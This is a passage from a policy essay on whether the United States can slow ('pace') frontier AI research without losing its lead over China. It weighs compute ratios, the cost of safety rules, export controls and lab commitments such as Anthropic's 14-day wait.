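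A single laboratory has less room to slow down. OpenAI has 5.1 times the compute of ByteDance's Seed, so if both use half of it for research, OpenAI could match Seed's research compute with 10% of its total. That would be a fivefold cut in OpenAI's research compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, OpenAI's research would run at about 45% of its present speed.

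But Seed also learns from American models and methods, which may be worth a threefold increase in compute. OpenAI would then need three times Seed's research compute, or about 29% of its own total compute, to be safe from being overtaken. Cutting back to that level would slow its research to about 77% of its present speed. If Seed moved all its chips into research, OpenAI would need 59% of its total compute for research and could not safely slow down at all.

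These rough figures suggest that a leading laboratory could do research perhaps a quarter slower without losing its lead, and at half speed only if it kept its secrets. Larsen and Dean propose a 15% cap, with independent auditors checking how each company uses its chips. This would go further, leaving OpenAI with only 1.5 times as much research compute as Seed. In their illustration of a similar shift, research that makes models more capable falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would therefore have much more to sell, but its models would improve more slowly.

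Slower American research would probably slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, argues that the United States needs China's agreement only if China could otherwise overtake it. The United States has more room to slow down alone if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress than if Chinese laboratories have stayed close mainly through their own skill.

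### The cost of ordinary safety rules

Scott Alexander made a simpler comparison in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, while defending modest safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find.

He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the share to about 1%. He guessed that the next round of rules, such as outside audits and location checks for chips, might add another 1%.

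A 2% cost would mean that a country able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Alexander estimates, that cost would shorten the lead by only three to six days, measured on a logarithmic scale. Large chip exports would shorten it by 8 to 17 months, based on a projection he cites that they would cut the American advantage to about twofold.

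The comparison would hold even if his estimate were far too low. If ten separate rules each added 10%, costs would rise 2.6-fold and the lead would shrink by 5 to 10 months, which is still less than the exports would shrink it. He worries more about rules on the *use* of AI, because a surplus of chips doesn't help a hospital that gives up on AI over the paperwork. A Colorado law, for example, requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI.

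Pacing is a much bigger step than anything Alexander was defending. Cutting research from half of a company's compute to 15% reduces it 3.3-fold, which is equivalent to 6 to 13 months by his conversion. That is in the same range as the effect of the chip exports he opposes. However, a company that paces its research can return the chips to research if China gets too close, while nobody can recall exported chips from Chinese data centres.

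### If China pools its compute or the export controls fail

Parrack lists three objections to relying on compute, and the first is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports this worry. It focuses on whether China can concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match the American leaders, and treats national totals as irrelevant. CSIS thinks China already has enough chips for training runs that use about 100,000 of them, and possibly several times that, but expects a frontier model to need millions by 2030 if current trends continue.

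A Chinese project with two-thirds of the compute in China would already have more compute for research than OpenAI uses, so no American laboratory could slow down on its own and be sure of staying ahead. The five leading American developers could match such a project with 18% of their combined compute, but only if they shared the work. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

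The best reply is that American companies wouldn't have to pool their compute in advance, because a Chinese merger would be slow and hard to hide, while an American company can reassign its own chips quickly. Slowing down would therefore require a condition for speeding up again and good intelligence about Chinese data centres. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without China's cooperation.

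The second objection, that export controls might fail, is more serious because failure would reduce the compute ratio. At 2 to 1, the United States could still match China's research, but five competing companies could not each do so. A country that slows down also gives its rival more time to buy, smuggle and make chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as facing a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and expects something in between.

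Pacing for a year or two seems compatible with that uncertainty, since China is unlikely to make enough chips of its own to close the gap before 2029. Pacing into the 2030s would be riskier because that limit may no longer hold. Supporters of pacing therefore tend to want tighter controls too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills on such controls and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

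### If the United States misjudges its lead

A country that slows down on purpose needs to know how far ahead it is. Estimates of China's lag based on public tests differ by months, and those tests don't cover unreleased models. Parrack's third objection is that the United States could fall behind while thinking it was matching China.

Some people think a country that lost its AI lead could not regain it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the arms maker Anduril, who argues that a country behind on missiles could always catch up by building more, but that a country with better AI will keep using it to build still better AI. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, also wants the United States to accelerate.

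At today's pace, the United States would have time to notice its lead shrinking. If American models improved at half their usual speed while Chinese models kept theirs, a six-month lead would last a year, or longer if Chinese progress also slowed. The United States could then move its chips back to research, and its larger supply would help it recover. But if automation had made research in both countries five times as fast, the same lead would last less than three months. Brose's fear would then be much more reasonable, because a laboratory with better algorithms might outpace one with more chips.

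Pacing AI development is safest before AI does most AI research, when a mistake would do the least harm. But this is also when companies and governments have the least evidence that they need it. If they waited until research had visibly accelerated, they would have better evidence but a much smaller margin for error.

### Can greater numbers make up for a weaker model?

As a fallback, Parrack argues that the United States could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker, even if the two countries' models were equally good. This numerical advantage is less reassuring if the Chinese model is better.

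If an American agent has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw in a network, the chance that at least one of nine independent agents finds it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. If the flaw is so subtle that each agent has only a 1% chance, the chance for nine is about 9%. An attacker with a stronger model needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed.

Models can also improve suddenly at work such as hacking. IFP describes Anthropic's Mythos as a significant jump in hacking ability and warns that in some fields, possibly including biology, nobody may be able to build defences before attackers use a new ability. The United States currently benefits from such jumps because its best models can carry out break-ins that Kimi K3 could not. It would be at risk if it slowed down enough for another country's models to overtake its own.

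Defenders have advantages besides numbers. They can read their own source code, repair it before an attack and disconnect the systems that matter most. But a few successful attacks on power grids or military networks could still do great harm. The United States therefore has good reason to stay ahead in model quality while it slows down, since it can't count on having more AI workers to make up for a weaker model. It can still pace development, but not so slowly that it loses its lead in model quality.

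### Where the leading laboratories stood

By autumn 2026 pacing had a lot of support, but there was little agreement on what it involved. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for it. In September, Karpf noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, called the consensus fragile and complained that no one knew what pacing meant in practice.

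Anthropic took the most specific steps. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh.

These delays are small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each would postpone AI that does all AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

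| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, postponing the pretraining run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is somewhat too low. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

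The United States could delay by two weeks without losing its lead even if its models were only a few months ahead. Whether it also has a compute lead matters more for the longer delays that people think safety requires. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. That delay would be risky for a country with a lead of four to eight months but may be possible for one with several times its rival's compute. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.
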